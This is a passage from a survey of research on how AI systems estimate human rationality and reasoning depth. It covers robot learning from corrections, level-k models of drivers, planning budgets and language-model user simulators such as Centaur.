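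Bobu and colleagues used a low β as a sign that the AI's list of possible goals is incomplete. Their robot arm moved a cup from a shelf to a table, and its list covered three things a person might care about: efficient movement, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. Twelve people guided the arm by hand to show what they wanted. When they kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their own body, a goal that was not on the list, β was low for every goal.

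The method failed when an unlisted goal resembled a listed one. From a different starting position, some people who kept the cup away from their body also happened to keep it away from the laptop. The robot then estimated a high β and inferred that they cared about the laptop.

In another experiment, 12 people pushed the arm to correct it while it was moving. The robot estimated β by comparing each push with the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knew about:

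β = n / (2λ × (size of the actual push² − size of the gentlest push²))

Here n is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is how much they dislike effort. If someone twists the cup upright and the robot takes only the cup's height into account, most of the effort looks wasted, so the estimated β is low and the robot learns little from the push. A robot with a fixed β would treat the small accidental change in height as intended. When people corrected something the robot didn't take into account, estimating β significantly reduced the harm from this kind of mistake. When they corrected something it did take into account, estimating β and using a fixed β worked equally well.

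Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could respond to a low β by asking for clarification or, in some settings, by ignoring the correction. Ignoring it is risky because the robot may have overlooked the reason for it. Under the check that Milli and colleagues proposed for the obedient AI, by contrast, an AI that often can't explain a person's orders keeps obeying them.

### Estimating a driver's level

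An AI can estimate a person's level in the same way it estimates β. In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) apply quantal level-k to recordings of traffic to estimate drivers' levels and what the drivers want at the same time. On real driving data, this method explained drivers' behaviour better than one that fixed in advance which driver would lead and which would follow.

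Levels can be hard to tell apart, however. When two cars approach a merge, a level-0 driver ignores the other car and keeps going. A level-1 driver expects this and brakes. A level-2 driver expects the other car to brake, so keeps going. Suppose the probability of keeping going is 90% at levels 0 and 2 and 20% at level 1, and the AI starts out treating all three levels as equally likely. If the driver keeps going, the AI's probability for level 1 falls to 10%, but levels 0 and 2 remain tied at 45% each. Observing more merges of this kind would never separate them. But a level-2 driver might brake after seeing that the other car isn't going to, while a level-0 driver would not.

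A self-driving car might estimate how rational a driver is by edging forward and watching the response. *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions* (2023) proposes a car that actively learns about drivers, and describes each driver by both a reasoning level and a rationality coefficient.

In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) replace the levels with two roles. A leader chooses a manoeuvre expecting the other car to adapt to it, and a follower adapts. The robot car estimates the driver's role and β together, and uses these estimates to decide which manoeuvres its safety system has to guard against. If the driver is clearly a follower, the robot car can ignore manoeuvres that a follower would be very unlikely to make. If neither role fits, the estimate of β falls and the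 robot car again guards against everything the driver could physically do. In tests with real traffic data, this system was less cautious than traditional ones that always assume the worst.

### Estimating how far ahead a person looks

A low β doesn't explain why someone makes mistakes. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, give the example of someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. They go to the orange star when it is easy to find, but settle for the blue one when finding the orange star takes a longer search. The Boltzmann model can't explain this change if the route to the orange star is equally long in both cases, because its predictions depend on what each option is worth and not on how hard it is to find.

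An AI can instead estimate how long a person plans before acting. The AI runs a planning method that improves its answer step by step and records which action the method would choose if it stopped after one step, two steps, and so on. It then finds which stopping points best explain the person's actions. One long run gives the predictions for every shorter one, so testing many stopping points takes little extra computation. An assistant that knew where someone's planning tends to stop could give them a hint at that point.

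This model predicted 44% of the moves of simulated maze-walkers, while the Boltzmann model predicted 20%. The Boltzmann model gave about the same β to walkers who looked 1 step ahead and walkers who looked 20 steps ahead. But the researchers generated the walkers with the same planning method that their model used, so the test shows only that the model can recover the right answer when its assumptions are true.

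The advantage was much smaller with real people. In chess, the model predicted 44.17% of moves when it estimated planning separately for players of different strengths. A model that instead estimated how closely players stuck to their habitual moves predicted 43.77%, and plain imitation predicted 42.06%.

The estimates made sense, since stronger players and players with more time seemed to plan for longer. Players also seemed to plan for longer against stronger opponents. This might mean that people try harder when they need to, but strong players also tend to face strong opponents, and the comparison did not track individual players across opponents.

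### Is there a stable trait to estimate?

An estimate of someone's rationality from one task is useful in another only if they are about as rational in both. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) tested this for level-k in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* by having the same people play two families of games. People's levels in one family did not correlate with their levels in the other, and did not predict which of two people would have the higher level there. Levels were fairly consistent within one family, but not within the other. An AI that has measured someone's level in one kind of task therefore has little reason to expect the same level in a different kind.

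A person's apparent level of reasoning depends on what they think of the other players. In *Beliefs and Endogenous Cognitive Levels*, Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) varied whom people believed they were facing in the guessing game, and their apparent levels changed. In one condition, the opponents were computers that chose at random. The best guess against them is about 33, the level-1 answer, however many steps a person can think. People may likewise change their level when they learn that their partner is a machine, because they expect machines to behave differently.

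Even knowing a person's level of reasoning may not be enough. In *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*, Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez (2025) had 194 people work with AI partners on a simulated rescue. In each pair, one partner was a medic and the other a firefighter, and each chose which of two rooms to search. The people could not see what their partner chose, so they could not reason beyond level 1. One AI, at level 1, learned from its own results and ignored its partner. Another, at level 2, predicted what a level-1 partner would do and chose accordingly.

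In simulations, a level-1 AI and a level-2 AI made a better team than two AIs at the same level. With people, the level-2 AI did no better than the level-1 AI. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result, teams scored 0.64 with the level-2 AI and 0.65 with the level-1 AI. A partner that chose at random scored 0.54, and an optimal one scored 0.86.

The level-2 AI had the right level, but it wrongly assumed that everyone learned from experience in the same standard way. This standard model matched at most 65% of people's choices, when a coin toss would match half. When the researchers fitted the model's settings to each person after the experiment, it matched 80%. That figure overstates how well an AI could predict a new partner, because the researchers tested the model on the same choices they had used to fit it.

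People also improved with practice, so a description of how someone behaves at the start soon goes out of date. An AI can estimate how a person learns, as Seow and colleagues did, or give older evidence less weight, as the drone did. Neither method accounts for people who adapt to the AI itself, as people did to Lu and colleagues' robot. If a robot backs away whenever someone moves unpredictably, people may learn that they don't need to make room for it, and estimates from their first meeting will no longer describe them.

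## Can a language model stand in for the person?

A language model can play a person in any task that can be described in words. It needs no hand-written theory of error, because it has learned from a vast amount of text in which people hesitate, misunderstand each other and change their minds. Even an AI that estimates a person's β or level, by contrast, needs a designer to choose the formula first. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmarks in customer service, software engineering and medical diagnosis that already use language models as the user. Developers increasingly train assistants with these simulated users too, so a mistake in the simulation can end up in the assistant.

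Developers can simulate a person by prompting a general-purpose model to act as one, which requires no human data. They can also fine-tune a model on records of what people did, which makes it a kind of clone.

### Prompted models expect too much of people

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, asked language models to predict people's choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. They compared the models' predictions with human choices on 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people, and with the rational answer, the gamble with the higher average payoff.

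People's choices correlated at 0.48 with the rational answer. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step first, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rational answer but only 0.61 with people's choices. Larger models predicted that people would be more rational. The correlation between predictions and the rational answer rose from 0.57 for Llama 3 8B to 0.80 for Llama 3 70B.

Step-by-step reasoning also made the models give the same answer every time. Suppose 65% of people take the better gamble. A model that predicts everyone will take it has a squared error of 0.35², or 0.12, while a model that predicts an even split has an error of 0.02. Reasoning made the larger Llama model better at identifying the more popular gamble, but it also raised the model's average squared error from 0.11 to 0.16. An assistant that used such predictions in Bayes' rule would have the same problem as one that assumes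 too high a β.

In a second experiment, the models had to infer a person's preferences from a choice that person had made. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those people made from the same choices. People overestimate how rational others are, so a simulated person can seem realistic to human judges and still behave unlike a real one.

Newer models seem to have kept this tendency. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models still maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* reports that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick expected other players in the guessing game to be more sophisticated than people are. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) puts their guesses at around 18, while Nagel's players averaged about 37.

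### One level where people have several

A group of simulated people should also vary as much as real people do. Teo tested this with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in 360 combinations of settings. In the guessing game, each model's guesses clustered at one or two numbers. The largest model almost always guessed 44.4, which is two thirds of two thirds of 100.

Developers can make a model's answers more varied by raising its temperature, which works like lowering β. Teo found that this spread the guesses out around the same number but did not move some of them to other levels of reasoning. Temperature therefore adds quantal noise but doesn't produce a cognitive hierarchy. Pooling models with different sizes and settings brought the spread closer to that of people. On Teo's measure, a single setup scored 0.109, the pool 0.179 and people 0.200.

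The models' behavior also didn't change over time the way people's does. In a public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens per round for ten rounds, and each token a player puts in a shared pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player. People start by giving about half their tokens, and in the data Teo used, they gave 0.91 tokens less each round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average, regardless of model size. Yet when Teo told the largest model how much the others were giving, it gave more when they gave more, in roughly the same proportion as cooperative people do.

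Teo concludes that each model recalls one fixed level of reasoning for each type of game. The guessing results only weakly support this. One compressed version of the 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 and another guessed 44.5, which is hard to explain by depth of reasoning. The Qwen 2.5 models are also old and small, and Teo notes that larger models have shown some of the missing behaviour, such as no longer cooperating in the last round.

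A model can also match people's average choices while learning differently. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that models learning from experience made human-like choices overall, but mostly because they gave too much weight to recent results.

More recent models can reason at a particular level when told which one. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, designed four games to separate the levels, since every level above 0 does the same thing in the stag hunt. In one, two players each ask for 50 to 70 points and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly 2 points less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on down to 50.

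When Zhang and Sarkar described the opponent's level, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose the right action 71 to 93% of the time, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 41 to 54% of the time, mostly because it stopped one level short. A developer could therefore try to build a varied population by giving simulated people different levels, but would need a theory or human data to decide how many people to put at each level.

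The models were much less reliable when they had to work out the opponent's level from 30 past moves. Their accuracy was 80 to 90% in the game with the bonuses, but 10 to 18% in an auction and below 3% in a bargaining game. When the opponent was at level 0, the models usually recognised this but still reasoned several steps too far. That would be a serious fault in a partner for real people, many of whom seem to be at level 0 in laboratory games. However, the opponents here were simulated using a quantal response formula.

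### What stands out to a model

In the colour-matching game, people coordinate by choosing what stands out. Language models are trained on much text about what stands out to people, so they might predict these choices better than theories that use only payoffs. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the questions from Bardsley and colleagues' two focal-point experiments, in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The main comparison used Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3, Qwen 2 and 2.5, and GPT-oss.

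The models coordinated about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where people relied more on shared culture. The models tended to choose whatever was in the middle. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled it. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their scores to the human level or above on both sets of questions.

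These scores measure how often two members of the same group choose the same answer. As with the self-play agents in the lever game, a high score therefore doesn't show that a model can coordinate with people.

Aharon and colleagues came closer to testing this by pairing GPT-oss with recorded human choices in a bargaining game. Two players each decide who should get each of several disks on a board, and both pay a penalty for every disk on which they disagree. The larger GPT-oss model was a much better partner than the smaller one. Both models earned about 28.5 points on average, but their human partners earned 32.0 points with the larger model and 18.8 with the smaller one.

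### A model trained on ten million choices

Fine-tuning should correct some of these faults, because the model learns from what people did instead of what they wrote. The largest attempt is Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned on data from 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. They described the experiments in plain text and trained the model to predict each choice from the text before it.

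Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's cross-entropy on their choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without this training and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. This means Centaur gave a typical choice a probability of about 64%, and the others 56 or 57%. Centaur also predicted best when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they added a third option to a task that had only two in the training data.

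The comparison put the specialised models at a disadvantage, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Researchers usually fit such models to each participant separately, but this test used them to predict participants whose data were left out of the fitting.

Their main criticism is that a model can predict each next choice well and still simulate the person poorly. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. The left one pays out 80% of the time and the right one 20%, but after 50 rounds the odds swap. Most people notice after a few losses and switch. A model that always predicts that the person will repeat their last choice will be right nearly every time, because people seldom switch. But if the model plays the game, it will never switch machines, even after the odds swap.

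Centaur had a milder form of this problem. When it played the game from its own earlier choices, it switched less clearly than the original Llama, and in some runs it never switched. Binz and colleagues had reported that in another task Centaur explored about as much as people do. But people explore more in that task when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, and Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce this effect. Like the clones that got stuck in Overcooked, Centaur was less human-like when it had to continue from its own choices.

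Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, questioned whether Centaur uses the description of the task. When they removed the instructions from four tasks, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did, and it did so even when they replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. When they left only the person's past choices, it outperformed those models on two of the four tasks. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns in people's answers, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

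The false instruction is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rest of the text still showed that the person was not answering "J" every time, so a good predictor should have ignored the instruction. Centaur also predicted best with the original text, so it must use some of the information in it. Using a person's habits helps when those habits already guide their choices, as the walker on the slow route showed. But it can't help predict the first choice in a new task, when there are no habits to use. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) adds that the model behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions, because nothing in it imposes the basic limits of human cognition.

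*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) defends such simulators on the condition that researchers keep checking them against people, and notes that Centaur's data are often hard to tell from human data. The best evidence for this position is in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), by Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, who include some of Centaur's creators and one of Namazova's co-authors. They had AI agents invent theories of how people choose between two products with several ratings each, some more reliable than others. The agents tested their theories only on Centaur's simulated choices, over 25 rounds of experiments.

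The researchers then checked the theories against ten experiments with real people. The best theory predicted the share of people who would choose each product to within roughly 14 percentage points, compared with 33 for a classic rule in which people decide by the most reliable rating that differs. Theories that the agents had developed from those same ten human experiments were off by about 13. In the best theory from Centaur, people check the ratings in order of reliability, stop if one difference stands out, and otherwise add everything up. The theory also includes the logit formula, with a β for each simulated person.

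Jagadish and colleagues argue that a simulator can have many faults and still show which of two theories is better. But their task avoided the weakness Namazova and colleagues had found, because every choice was independent and nobody received feedback. An assistant's user responds to what the assistant has just done, so success on this task is only weak evidence that Centaur would work as a practice partner.

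### When the assistant meets real users

Zhou and colleagues compared simulated users with real ones by having 31 language models and 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks, all with the same AI agent. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at once, rarely seemed unsure, and quietly tried something else when the agent made a mistake, whereas people complained. The agent therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people.

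The researchers combined six measures of resemblance into a score out of 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. The models also rated the agent more generously than people did, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings higher by 18% of the scale. The human customers were following a written role, so people with problems of their own might differ even more from the simulators.

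The gap also depends on who the real users are. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English worst. Switching the language model that played the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, which a developer could mistake for an improvement in the agent.

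These studies tested finished agents, while Suh and colleagues varied the simulated user that an assistant trained with. People who compared the two trained assistants preferred the one that had practised with the imitator of real users 57.3% of the time. The researchers also tested more versions of the assistant on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations with real users, using other language models as judges. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one.

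| Simulated user in training | Size (billions of parameters) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 14 | 55.4% |
| Role-player that starts with a real user's message | 14 | 59.9% |
| Role-player with an assigned personality | 14 | 61.3% |
| Role-player with an assigned personality, newer model | 32 | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 14 | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 32 | 75.0% |

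A larger model made a clearly better practice partner only when it had been fine-tuned on conversations with real users. Fine-tuning helped most in creative writing, where success depends on what the user wants, and had no significant benefit in mathematics and coding. However, WildBench and the fine-tuning data come from the same collection of conversations, which probably exaggerates the advantage. The advantage was smaller in the study with people.

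The results of Zhou and colleagues seem to show the opposite. UserLM-8B, which other researchers had fine-tuned on real users' messages in much the same way, scored 62.0 for resemblance, below GPT-5.1's 73.5. But it is a small model trained on open-ended chats, not customer service. A simulator that resembles people less on average may still be the better practice partner. In Minecraft and Hanabi, the human model that predicted people best did not produce the best partner.

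Suh and colleagues also found that developers can detect the problem before involving real users by testing an assistant with a kind of simulated user it wasn't trained with. Assistants trained with role-players did much worse with the fine-tuned simulator, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also did well with role-players.

### Putting a theory into a learned model

Simulators like Centaur have to learn everything about human choice from examples. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a learning program a theory to start from, called BEAST, which describes how people choose between gambles. BEAST assumes that people weigh the average payoffs but also imagine a few possible outcomes, sometimes in misleading ways, such as treating all outcomes as equally likely.

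The combined model, BEAST-GB, uses gradient boosting, which builds a prediction from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors that remain after the earlier ones. The trees receive the theory's own prediction and quantities derived from it, along with the details of the gambles. They only have to learn where the theory goes wrong, which takes less data than learning human choice from nothing. (piKL also mixes data with a theory, but it starts from learned habits and adds planning.)

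BEAST-GB won an open competition to predict choices between gambles. It then predicted people's choices in two large datasets better than both neural networks trained on extensive data and dozens of behavioural theories. In the matrix games of Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, a neural network was the benchmark for the theories.

BEAST-GB also predicted choices in new experiments better than a direct extrapolation from people's choices in earlier ones. The underlying theory, BEAST, helped even where it predicted poorly by itself, so a designer can benefit from a theory of human error without it being correct. But BEAST applies to gambles whose payoffs a researcher can list. When someone asks an assistant for help with an essay, there is no such list from which to calculate the theory's prediction.
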